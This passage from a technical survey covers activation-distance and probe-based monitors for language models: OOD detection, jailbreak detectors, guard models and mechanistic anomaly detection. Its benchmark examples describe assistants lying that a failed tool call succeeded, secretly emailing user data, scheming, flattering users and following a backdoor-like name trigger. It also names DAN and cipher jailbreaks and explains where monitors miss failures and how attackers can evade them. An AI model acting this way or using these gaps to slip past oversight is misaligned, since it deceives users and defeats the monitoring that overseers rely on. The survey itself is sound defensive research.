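The second uses hidden activations. Igeood fits a Gaussian to each class at each layer, with one variance per coordinate and no correlations. It treats a new activation as the mean of another Gaussian with the same variances and computes the Fisher–Rao distance to the nearest class. If a coordinate is z standard deviations from the class mean, the formula simplifies to

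√2 arccosh(1 + z²/4)

The score is the square root of the sum of these squared values over all coordinates. For z = 1, 10 and 100, the values are about 0.98, 5.6 and 12.0. Small deviations therefore count almost exactly as they do in diagonal Mahalanobis distance, but large ones count for much less, because the shortest path between two Gaussians can pass through wider ones, where the same gap between means matters less. If the path could change only the mean, the distance would equal Mahalanobis distance.

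Gomes and colleagues combined the scores from all layers and compared this method with Lee and colleagues' version of Mahalanobis distance, which also combines layers. They used two networks and three datasets of small photographs. The table gives the average percentage of out-of-distribution images detected at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Data used for tuning | Mahalanobis | Igeood |
|---|---|---|
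| 1,000 images from each foreign test collection | 81.1 | 92.9 |
| Adversarially altered normal images | 77.0 | 79.5 |

The large gain in the first row is not a fair measure of the distance, because only Igeood fitted Gaussians to the foreign images, which a monitor for unknown anomalies cannot do. Both methods used those images to choose their layer weights. Without foreign images, the average gain was 2.5 points, and Igeood did worse than Mahalanobis distance in three of the six combinations of network and training data. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Fisher–Rao formula, because Igeood also ignores correlations and adds the output-based score.

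Igeood's output score was tested only against other output-based methods. It detected 51.6% of out-of-distribution images, versus 51.1% for a score based on the logits and 44.9% for the highest class probability. These differences are small compared with the variation between datasets.

Igeood doesn't use the pullback metric G. Its feature score takes Fisher information from Gaussians fitted to the activations, so it contains no information about how a change in an activation affects the output. In this sense Mahalanobis distance is also Fisher-based, a connection that *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) derives for Gaussian classes. For a single Gaussian, the argument has three steps:

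1. The gradient of the log density at h with respect to the mean μ is g = Σ⁻¹(h − μ).
2. The Fisher information matrix for μ is Σ⁻¹. Its inverse, Σ, measures the size of a gradient.
3. The squared size of the gradient is gᵀΣg = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), which is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) uses the same kind of score with a neural network in place of the Gaussian. The score is the size of the gradient of an input's log probability with respect to the network's parameters, measured with the Fisher information matrix. For a language model, such a score would measure how sensitive a text's log probability is to the weights, rather than how an activation affects the next token.

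Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also included GradNorm, which uses the ordinary size of a gradient with respect to the weights. On the vision transformer, it was among the winners in one setting, and in four when they first projected the features onto the main directions of the predicted class.

Few Fisher-based detectors are known, and Igeood's small advantage over Mahalanobis distance was measured on image classifiers that are now old. None of these studies tests whether G helps detect unfamiliar inputs from a language model's hidden states.

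### The argument that distances answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas cannot fix the main problem. For distance-based methods, their argument runs as follows:

1. The aim is to find out whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A distance measures whether the input's features are far from the training features.
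3. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate normal inputs from foreign ones.
4. Even if some features do separate them, which ones matter depends on the foreign data, which the detector has not seen.
5. A distance fitted only to normal data is therefore unreliable as a general test for foreign inputs.

For the third premise, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance detected dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of only 0.537. In the two main directions of the feature space, the dogs lay almost on top of the cats. Training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, since either is easy to tell from an airplane or a truck.

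To measure the problem in larger classifiers, they trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both normal and foreign images. They treat its remaining error as unavoidable for any method that uses those features. I think this goes too far, because other detectors can outperform a linear classifier. If foreign features surrounded the normal ones, no linear classifier could separate the two groups, but distance to the mean could do so perfectly. The test is still useful for showing how much information a linear classifier can extract.

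The fourth premise has stronger support. Li, Lu and colleagues computed principal components from normal and foreign features together, using four ImageNet classifiers and three foreign collections. They tried Mahalanobis distance with the first 32, 64, 128 and 256 components and kept the best number for each foreign collection. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier.

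This is an oracle experiment because it uses information that a real monitor would not have. In one of the vision transformers, the 32 components that helped detect unfamiliar objects also made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals. A developer who tunes the directions on one kind of anomaly may therefore weaken the monitor against others.

Dilution helps explain why the right directions matter so much. Balachandran shows that when the mean of Gaussian data shifts but its covariance does not, how well Mahalanobis distance detects the shift depends on the shift's Mahalanobis length, not its direction. The score therefore cannot give extra weight to the direction that separates the shifted data from the original.

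A more accurate model of the normal data doesn't necessarily improve detection. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet classifier and gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The fit to normal data got worse, but detection of unfamiliar objects improved at every step. This happens because the best score for separating two distributions is the ratio of their densities, and a detector fitted to normal data estimates only one of those densities.

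The argument also applies to scores based on the model's output. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may give similar probabilities to both labels for an ordinary but ambiguous photograph, and may label an airplane with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a language model, BART, that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs based on image captions as the out-of-distribution data. At a false positive rate of 5%, four uncertainty scores each missed about 95% of these pairs. But the captions pose the same kind of question as the training data, so a confident answer may often be correct. Whether the monitor should flag them depends on what the developer wants to know.

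### Replies, and what the argument rules out

One reply is that language models learn much broader features than a classifier with three labels, because predicting the next word in many kinds of text requires them to pick up on topic, language and style. Complete overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs should therefore be less common. Larger image models do show some improvement. But the linear classifier still had an error (one minus its AUROC) of more than 5% in separating ImageNet photographs from unfamiliar objects with the largest model that Li, Lu and colleagues tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

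Broader features help more with the third premise than with the fourth. On the newsgroup test, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples identified the Mac hardware posts from RoBERTa's activations with an AUROC of 0.91, but the best distance reached only 0.57. The activations therefore contained information that the distance failed to detect. Learning more features can make this problem worse by adding directions that are irrelevant to any particular anomaly. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may have the opposite effect, which would explain why it helped plain Mahalanobis distance so much in the BERT tests by Ren and colleagues.

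Another reply is that a detector can be useful without being optimal. On the summarising model, at a false positive rate of 5%, Mahalanobis distance missed 0.17% of chat dialogues but 92% of CNN and Daily Mail articles. A developer who mainly wants to catch clearly different inputs could reasonably use it. The argument shows that good results on one kind of foreign input don't guarantee good results on another, and Li, Lu and colleagues accept that these methods can do reasonably well on benchmarks.

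By this argument, a low Mahalanobis distance is not evidence that an input is familiar, and developers cannot use normal data alone to find a set of directions that is best for every anomaly. A high distance still shows that an activation is unusual relative to the reference set, if the mean and covariance estimates are sound. Developers can improve detection of a known threat by using examples of it to choose directions, but they then need to test the monitor on other threats too.

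Fisher distance weights directions by their effect on the output, which requires no foreign examples, but a foreign input may differ from familiar ones in directions that have little effect on the output. If the airplane–cat–truck classifier gives a dog the same probabilities as a typical cat, the Fisher–Rao distance between their outputs is zero. More generally, the last hidden state determines the output, so no distance between outputs can separate two groups of inputs whose last hidden states have the same distribution.

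The argument therefore applies at least as strongly to Fisher distance when it is used to detect unfamiliar inputs. It applies much less when the developer wants to know whether a change inside the model will alter what it writes next, which Fisher distance was designed to measure. Using both distances would cover more cases but would still miss an input that produces ordinary activations and an ordinary output. In the tests by Li, Lu and colleagues, adding an output-based score to Mahalanobis distance helped some models detect textures but did not consistently improve detection on the other two foreign collections.

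## Detecting jailbreaks and misaligned responses

Developers usually use a guard model to detect unsafe conversations. A guard model can do well on the kinds of failure in its training data and still miss new ones. A distance measure needs no examples of the failure, so it might catch some of what the guard model misses, provided that unsafe conversations also produce unusual internal states in the language model.

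### A benchmark of unseen failures

This is hard to test on existing guard models, because developers have already trained them on vast collections of unsafe conversations. A researcher would first have to discover several new kinds of failure, and the next generation of models would probably train on those too. Feng and colleagues avoid the problem in their MOOD benchmark by training their own monitors on data that leaves out seven known failures. Their guard learns from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then meets these failures for the first time in the test:

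- Jailbreaks, such as harmful requests written in a simple code.
- Deception about missing tools. In one case, a function for creating a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- Hidden tool calls. When a user asks whether 17 is prime, the assistant first emails the user's data to someone else, then answers without mentioning it.
- Code with security flaws, written in response to ordinary programming requests.
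- Scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to hide it.
- Extreme sycophancy, where the assistant flatters users instead of telling them the truth.
- Controlling advice, which nudges users towards actions that harm them.

For the last three, the prompts come from the same source as the training data and only the replies are new, so a monitor that reads only the prompts could not detect them.

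To check that the guard's training data lacked these failures, Feng and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the training and test conversations. The judge found each failure's defining property in at least 92.8% of that failure's test conversations. For six of the seven failures, it found the property in less than 3% of the training conversations. The exception was controlling advice, at 7.8%, and they attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the judge. The underlying language models' pretraining data may still have described such failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is unacceptable mainly in later training, which they did control.

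### What distance adds to a guard model

The distance part of the monitor is a Gaussian fitted to the guard's own final-layer activations on safe training conversations. The combined score is

guard score + λ × Mahalanobis distance

The weight λ is needed because typical distances run from 50 to 100, while guard scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues use the largest λ that does not lower recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, so the seven failures do not influence the choice. They also test perplexity under a language model they fine-tuned on safe conversations. Each threshold flags 1% of normal conversations.

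The table gives the percentage of conversations that each monitor caught, using Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
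| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling advice | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report the averages in the second-to-last row, which include the familiar conversations. On unseen failures alone, every monitor performs worse than its reported average, but the gain from Mahalanobis distance is slightly larger, at 6.8 percentage points instead of 6.0.

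Most of that gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. Even the best combination caught less than 10% of cases for each of the two kinds of tool deception and for insecure code. Adding perplexity to the combination of the guard and Mahalanobis distance lowered recall on all three.

Mahalanobis distance also improved the average for the other five models tested, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across all six, the gain ranged from 2.6 points for Gemma 2 27B to 7.6 for Qwen2.5-32B. With both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity added, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters reached 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% that a guard about 20 times larger reached without them. But adding perplexity to Mahalanobis distance lowered the average for the two largest models.

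Using more guards of the same type did not help. Feng and colleagues trained five guards and took the highest of their scores, which gave an average of 37.1%, compared with 38.8% for a single guard. The five guards' scores were highly correlated, so they tended to miss the same conversations.

How much distance helps depends heavily on how many false alarms a developer will accept. Adding Mahalanobis distance to the 9-billion-parameter guard raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a false positive rate of 2%, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. These figures come from a separate comparison, which gives 43.1% instead of 44.8% for the 1% threshold, so differences of a point or two may not mean much. At 0.5%, only about 11 of the 2,160 normal conversations lie above the threshold, so a few unusual ones can shift the threshold substantially. The small gain at 0.5% is still a serious limitation,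 because a service with millions of users may need a rate well below that.

### Unfamiliar but harmless conversations

The guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations described earlier. The guard alone flagged none, and the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9%.

The monitor flagged nearly all of these harmless conversations but missed 98.2% of the insecure code. Relative to their normal spread, the guard's activations apparently shifted much more with a change of language than with a dangerous flaw in a program. A high score means that a conversation is unfamiliar, and someone still has to check whether it is unsafe.

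Once a reviewer has established that a kind of conversation is harmless, a few examples in the reference set can remove most of the false alarms, as the drop to 7.6% with 20 Swahili conversations showed. So few examples can matter because they add variance along a direction in which the reference set had almost none. Suppose every Swahili conversation differs from the reference mean by the same shift, with squared Mahalanobis length D², and that such conversations make up a small share f of the updated set. The shift's new squared length is then approximately

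D² / (1 + fD²)

With 20 Swahili conversations among 40,000 and D² = 6,000, f is 0.0005 and the squared length falls from 6,000 to 1,500.

The repair may also make unsafe conversations in Swahili harder to detect, because they would share the same shift and the updated distance would give them lower scores too. The update left average recall unchanged on the original test sets, but this doesn't rule out lower recall in Swahili. The false positive rate is still 7.6%, well above the 1% target.

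### Why Mahalanobis distance and perplexity catch different failures

Perplexity helped more than Mahalanobis distance in detecting sycophancy, but only Mahalanobis distance helped detect tool deception. To find out why, Feng and colleagues looked at perplexity token by token. Flattery makes many tokens in a reply surprising, which raises the average perplexity of the whole conversation, whereas a lie about a failed function call may involve only a few surprising tokens.

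For example, suppose ordinary tokens in a 200-token conversation each have a perplexity of 5. Sixty flattering tokens with a perplexity of 15 each would raise the average to 8, but five tokens in a false claim with a perplexity of 50 each would raise it only to 6.1.

In a plot of the leading principal components of activations from the guard based on Qwen2.5-32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophancy and controlling advice lay near that line, while tool deception and insecure code lay far from it. Adding the Mahalanobis distance produced the largest relative gains for the sets farthest from the line.

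However, relative gains exaggerate the pattern. Recall for insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain but only 3.2 points. Recall for jailbreaks rose 22.2 points, from 32.0% to 54.2%. The plot may also omit the directions that affect the score most, because Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions with little variance. A set can look clearly separate in the plot and still fall below the alarm threshold.

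Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard's activations may lose distinctions that its training didn't require, which would explain why some unseen failures look almost normal. The same problem affects the classifier whose training didn't require it to tell dogs from cats.

### Following distance over tokens and layers

Feng and colleagues compute their distance from one activation per conversation. Some jailbreak detectors instead track how distances change as the model writes its answer or as the prompt passes through the model's layers.

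*TrajGuard* follows the answer. Its two reference regions come from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions, and the monitor works as follows:

1. At each of eight layers, it averages the activations of the last three tokens and projects the result onto 64 principal components.
2. It subtracts the Mahalanobis distance to the malicious centre from the distance to the benign centre. A positive result means that the activation is closer to the malicious one.
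3. It smooths these differences over eight tokens, averages them across the layers and blends the result into a running score.
4. If the running score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks a language model whether the partial answer is safe.

A detector may do better to wait until the model starts writing, because a jailbreak's wording often disguises the request. At the end of the prompt, the activations of many jailbreaks overlapped with those of harmless prompts, but they moved towards the malicious region as the model wrote the harmful content. This shift happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama-2-7B. For most attacks, the detector raised the alarm 18 to 33 tokens into the answer.

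The evaluation used 12 kinds of jailbreak, based on 100 harmful requests, against four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the 12 kinds. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are guard models.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Trajectory monitor with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
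| Mistral-7B | 75 | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 24 | 8 | 5 |

The trajectory monitor's margin over Qwen3Guard is small, and Qwen3Guard did slightly better on Mistral-7B. The comparison also favours the monitor, because both guards processed only the prompt while the monitor could track the answer. The difference matters most for requests written in cipher. Llama Guard 3 stopped none of the successful cipher attacks on any of the four models, while the trajectory monitor reduced their average success rate from 29% to 14%. A model has to decipher such a request to answer it, which may make the attack detectable in its activations.

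These results depend on the judge. Without it, the false positive rate on Vicuna-7B rose to 18.4% on a mixture of general instructions and harmless questions that sound dangerous, although the threshold was meant to flag at most 0.5% of harmless cases. With the judge, false positives increased by about 1%. The monitor called the judge 0.06 times per general instruction but 0.47 times per dangerous-sounding question. The monitor therefore used distance mainly to decide when to run a check that takes more compute. This kept the average delay to 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 42.8 for Qwen3Guard.

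*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, a detector that follows a prompt through the model's layers and decides whether it is a jailbreak before the model answers. MTK uses a reference set of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their Euclidean distance from the new prompt's last token, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the ten closest references are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If the five closest are malicious and the next ten are harmless, the average is 10.5.

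This gives one number per layer. An isolation forest learns the usual pattern of these numbers from harmless prompts and flags departures from it. It scores each point by how easily random cuts separate that point from the others. The internal states of jailbreaks are often near those of malicious prompts in early layers and move towards those of harmless prompts in later layers, sometimes crossing back and forth.

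Using ranks instead of raw Euclidean distances keeps the last layers from dominating. Activations grow longer with depth, which makes distances larger, but multiplying every distance in a layer by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. Ranks still depend on the coordinates, because stretching some directions more than others can change which reference is nearest.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK with ten kinds of jailbreak on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with seven other detectors. MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of jailbreak and model.

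| Model | MTK | SelfDefend | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.940 | 0.848 | 0.776 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.944 | 0.837 | 0.584 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.953 | 0.848 | 0.789 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.923 | 0.855 | 0.895 |

SelfDefend uses GPT-3.5 to check the prompt. HiddenDetect measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and a direction associated with refusals. Its results varied much more from model to model than SelfDefend's.

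Despite its high AUROC, MTK detected far fewer jailbreaks at very low false positive rates. On GCG, a common automated attack, it detected 93% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1%, and 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect detected 83%, 52%, and 3% at the same rates.

MTK rarely flagged harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request for help with a bomb-shaped cake. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it flagged 2% of these and caught 95% of jailbreaks. The reference set probably explains part of the low false alarm rate, since a quarter of its harmless prompts were of this type and came from the same collection as the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues had also kept only the prompts of this type that the model was willing to answer. Giving other detectors the same kind of examples reduced their false alarms, but in most cases they then caught fewer jailbreaks.

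The choice of references also affected MTK's average AUROC on three attacks. Using 200 reference prompts of each type instead of 800 lowered it from 0.938 to 0.838. It was 0.880 when Zhang and colleagues varied the datasets that supplied the references.

Zhang and colleagues note that plain distances between embeddings are enough to detect simple handwritten jailbreaks with near-perfect accuracy. One example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which tells the model to play a character without rules. Many such prompts reuse the same distinctive wording, which probably makes them easy to detect. Even within MTK, Euclidean distance worked slightly better than cosine distance.

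Neither evaluation includes an ordinary Mahalanobis detector, so it is unclear how much of the performance comes from following the trajectory. All the models in the two tables are small and date from 2023 or 2024, although the trajectory monitor kept the average attack success rate to about 5% on the larger Qwen3-32B. Attackers can optimise inputs to look normal to detectors of this kind, as *TrajGuard* acknowledges, so results on fixed attacks overstate the protection these detectors give.

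### Supervised probes on activations

AI companies that monitor activations have mostly published results for supervised probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations from labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each coordinate of the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results.

Training on labeled text addresses dilution directly, because it can find the direction that separates unsafe text from safe text. The separation doesn't seem to depend on safety training in the monitored model. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts also formed separate groups inside models that had only been pretrained.

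In the largest recent test, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), the company Reflection AI trained a probe to detect misuse of its Beam model for cyberattacks. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and produces a score at every token, using a memory of earlier tokens. It was trained on more than a million labelled passages from conversations in which the model worked as an agent. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. A monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%.

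Part of that gap may arise because the same language model labelled both the training and the test passages, and the probe was trained on its labels while Kimi K3 was not. In a replay of attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when Alfano and colleagues counted every attack flagged by the end of the response as blocked. Running the probe on a separate GPU slowed the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

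Google DeepMind has put probes into its Gemini models to detect cyber misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes had error rates comparable to those of a Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to Flash reduced the error below that of either method alone, though these estimates were very uncertain.

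Probes can also fail when inputs change. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over many tokens hides a few harmful ones, just as it weakens a distance. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 are harmful and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 5. Kramár and colleagues therefore built probes that use the highest token score instead of the average. This helped with long texts, but the probes still needed varied training data to work on other kinds of input, and the problem of shifts such as new jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations was only partly solved.

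*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, using a much stricter threshold that refuses only 0.1% of ordinary chat conversations. The probe resisted jailbreaks almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a smaller classifier. The separate classifiers shared more errors with each other than with the probe, so combining a classifier with the probe works better than combining two classifiers. A similar reason probably explains why adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard in MOOD helps, while adding four more guards did not.

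These results are much better than anything in MOOD, but the companies mostly tested their probes on kinds of misuse that the training data covered. The MOOD guard also did well on familiar unsafe conversations, catching 90.8% of them, but it averaged only 31.3% on the seven unseen failures.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether broader labels would close this gap. For each of the seven failures, they trained a guard on the original data plus examples of the other six, then tested it on the one left out. With Gemma 2 9B, these guards caught an average of 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original guard with Mahalanobis distance. Some of the improvement came from similarities between the failures, since training on one kind of tool deception helps a guard detect the other. The gains were uneven. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming, but on jailbreaks it reached only 61.2%, below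 the 64.7% that Mahalanobis distance achieved without the extra examples. On insecure code, recall was 1.9% with the extra examples and 1.8% with Mahalanobis distance.

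## Detecting a changed mechanism behind ordinary inputs

A model can give a normal-looking answer to a normal-looking input for an unusual reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag these cases by checking whether the internal process behind an answer matches the one the model uses on trusted data.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. If a thief swaps it for a perfect fake, the model may predict the same images for a different reason. Standard outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model can process an unusual input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. The center hoped to find formal explanations of a model's behaviour and test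 whether they still applied to a new input. Distance measures are a cruder approach that assumes a different process produces unusual activations.

### Models with two ways of answering

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for this by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. For addition problems, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the correct sum by one, so the model answers 36 for 12 + 14. In natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the answer under Bob's rule depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never". Bob's rules often give the right answer, so checking answers is not enough to tell which process the model used.

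They fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 tasks. The detector used only Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter) as its reference set, and had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's:

1. At each layer, train a linear probe on Alice's easy questions to predict whether she would call the statement true.
2. Join the probe outputs from all layers into one vector, with one number per layer.
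3. Score each new vector by its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors for Alice's easy questions.

This replaces thousands of coordinates with a few dozen numbers that all concern the answer, which greatly reduces dilution. The best probes gave an average AUROC of 0.95. Scores were close to 1 on most tasks, but lower on book authors, capital cities and science questions, where the models' behavior differed less between Alice and Bob.

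These results are now mainly of historical interest, because a detector could score perfectly on the test just by detecting which of the two names was in the prompt. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, from the group that led the experiment, describes this flaw.

### The 2025 follow-up

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the shortcut harder to use by replacing the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set used four Alice-like names, and the test set used 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names, so even normal test prompts contained unfamiliar names. With the extra names, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations rose on modular addition (addition with remainders) but fell or stayed the same on every other task.

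They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared several kinds of features:

- Activations from the residual stream.
- Attributions, which estimate how much the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if each attention head's output were replaced, for example by its average.
- Probe shifts, which estimate how much such replacements could reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's answers.
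- Activations re-expressed by a sparse autoencoder or by a normalizing flow, a network trained to map activations to a simple, known distribution.

Besides Mahalanobis distance, the scores included the local outlier factor, which checks whether reference points are sparser around a new point than around its neighbours. Two of the other scores also used the unlabelled test data. One fitted a mixture of two Gaussians, and the other, called quantum entropy, gave extra weight to directions in which the test data varied more than the trusted data. The table gives the AUROC averaged over tasks.

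| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shifts, Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shifts, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, diagonal Mahalanobis | – | 0.729 |
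| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow, probability density | – | 0.581 |
| Activations, Gaussian mixture (with test data) | 0.778 | – |
| Activations, quantum entropy (with test data) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Quantum entropy probably did best because all of Bob's prompts use the same faulty rule, so together they reveal a shared direction. It would have less of an advantage if anomalies were rare or each had a different cause.

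On activations, Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions was only 0.60, so changing the features affected the results more than changing the distance.

Differences between tasks were much larger. These AUROCs are averages over layers:

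| Task | Mistral, activations, Mahalanobis | Mistral, attributions, local outlier factor | Llama, activations, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.853 | 0.907 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.936 |
| Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.791 | 0.867 |
| Squaring | – | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| City population | 0.867 | 0.776 | 0.504 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.812 | 0.789 | 0.513 |
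| Natural language inference | 0.549 | 0.825 | 0.525 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.597 | 0.480 | 0.532 |
| Science questions | 0.464 | 0.575 | 0.419 |

Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, language inference and science tasks, so the detector had no changed behaviour to find, and its low scores there are not failures. Llama did learn to do so on population and sentiment, but Mahalanobis distance still scored close to chance on those tasks. In the science task, the answer was also "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions, so even Alice's test prompts differed sharply from the reference set.

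Johnston and colleagues found that detection depended on how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were. They measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the two groups' means by the total variance. No Mahalanobis detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Dilution would produce a similar pattern. If all 4,096 directions had equal variance, a ratio of 0.01 would give an AUROC of about 0.63, and a ratio of 0.1 would give more than 0.99.

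### Picking the best layer afterwards

On natural language inference, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations averaged 0.549 over all layers but reached 0.726 at layer 25. Reporting 0.726 as the detector's performance would be misleading, because finding layer 25 required labelled examples of the anomaly.

Chance is part of the problem. Suppose a detector is useless at all 32 layers and is tested on 200 normal and 200 anomalous prompts. Each layer's measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 0.56. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their highest score would average less than that, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a score of 0.726.

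The larger problem is that a layer can be good for one anomaly and bad for another. Layer 25 scored 1.000 on addition, subtraction and multiplication but only 0.384 on the science questions, below its detector's average of 0.464. A developer who chose it for its arithmetic results would have made the monitor worse on science. For each detector, the results list the same "best" layer on almost every task, which suggests that Johnston and colleagues chose it once for all tasks. Choosing once limits the overstatement on any single task, but the choice still depends on the test results.

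Combining the scores from all layers by a fixed rule avoids having to choose a layer. With this approach, the local outlier factor on Mistral's attributions reached 0.957 on natural language inference. But the same combination scored 0.432 on sentiment, so picking that detector because of its result on inference would repeat the mistake. A fair test would choose the layer and the detector on some tasks and report results on others.

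### What each distance could detect

The name in the prompt changes the activations whether or not it changes how the model computes its answer, so a high Mahalanobis distance could reflect the name, the faulty rule, or an internal signal that Bob's rule applies. Using many names makes it harder for a detector to rely on a particular word, but fine-tuning still trains the model to sort names into two groups, and the detector could pick up that grouping.

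Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree. If the detectors relied on wrong answers, they should have done better where the two disagree. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect a different process behind the same answer, but a detector that responded only to the name would produce the same result.

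Other evidence is mixed. Mistral hardly changed its behaviour for Bob on modular addition, yet Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups well. The detector may have responded to the names, or the model may have represented Bob's role without being able to compute his answers. But Llama's scores were near chance on hemisphere and language inference, so different names alone are not always enough for detection. A useful control would be to run the detector on the model before fine-tuning, when the names have no special meaning and any success would have to come from the names themselves.

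Fisher distance would miss Bob's rule wherever it gives the same answer as Alice's, because the name doesn't affect the output there. For example, only Bob accepts "12 + 14 = 36", while both reject "12 + 14 = 50". Suppose that changing Alice to Bob moves the activation three standard deviations along the same direction in both prompts. The Mahalanobis length of the change is then 3 in both. Its Fisher length is large for the first statement if that direction decides between "True" and "False", but close to zero for the second.

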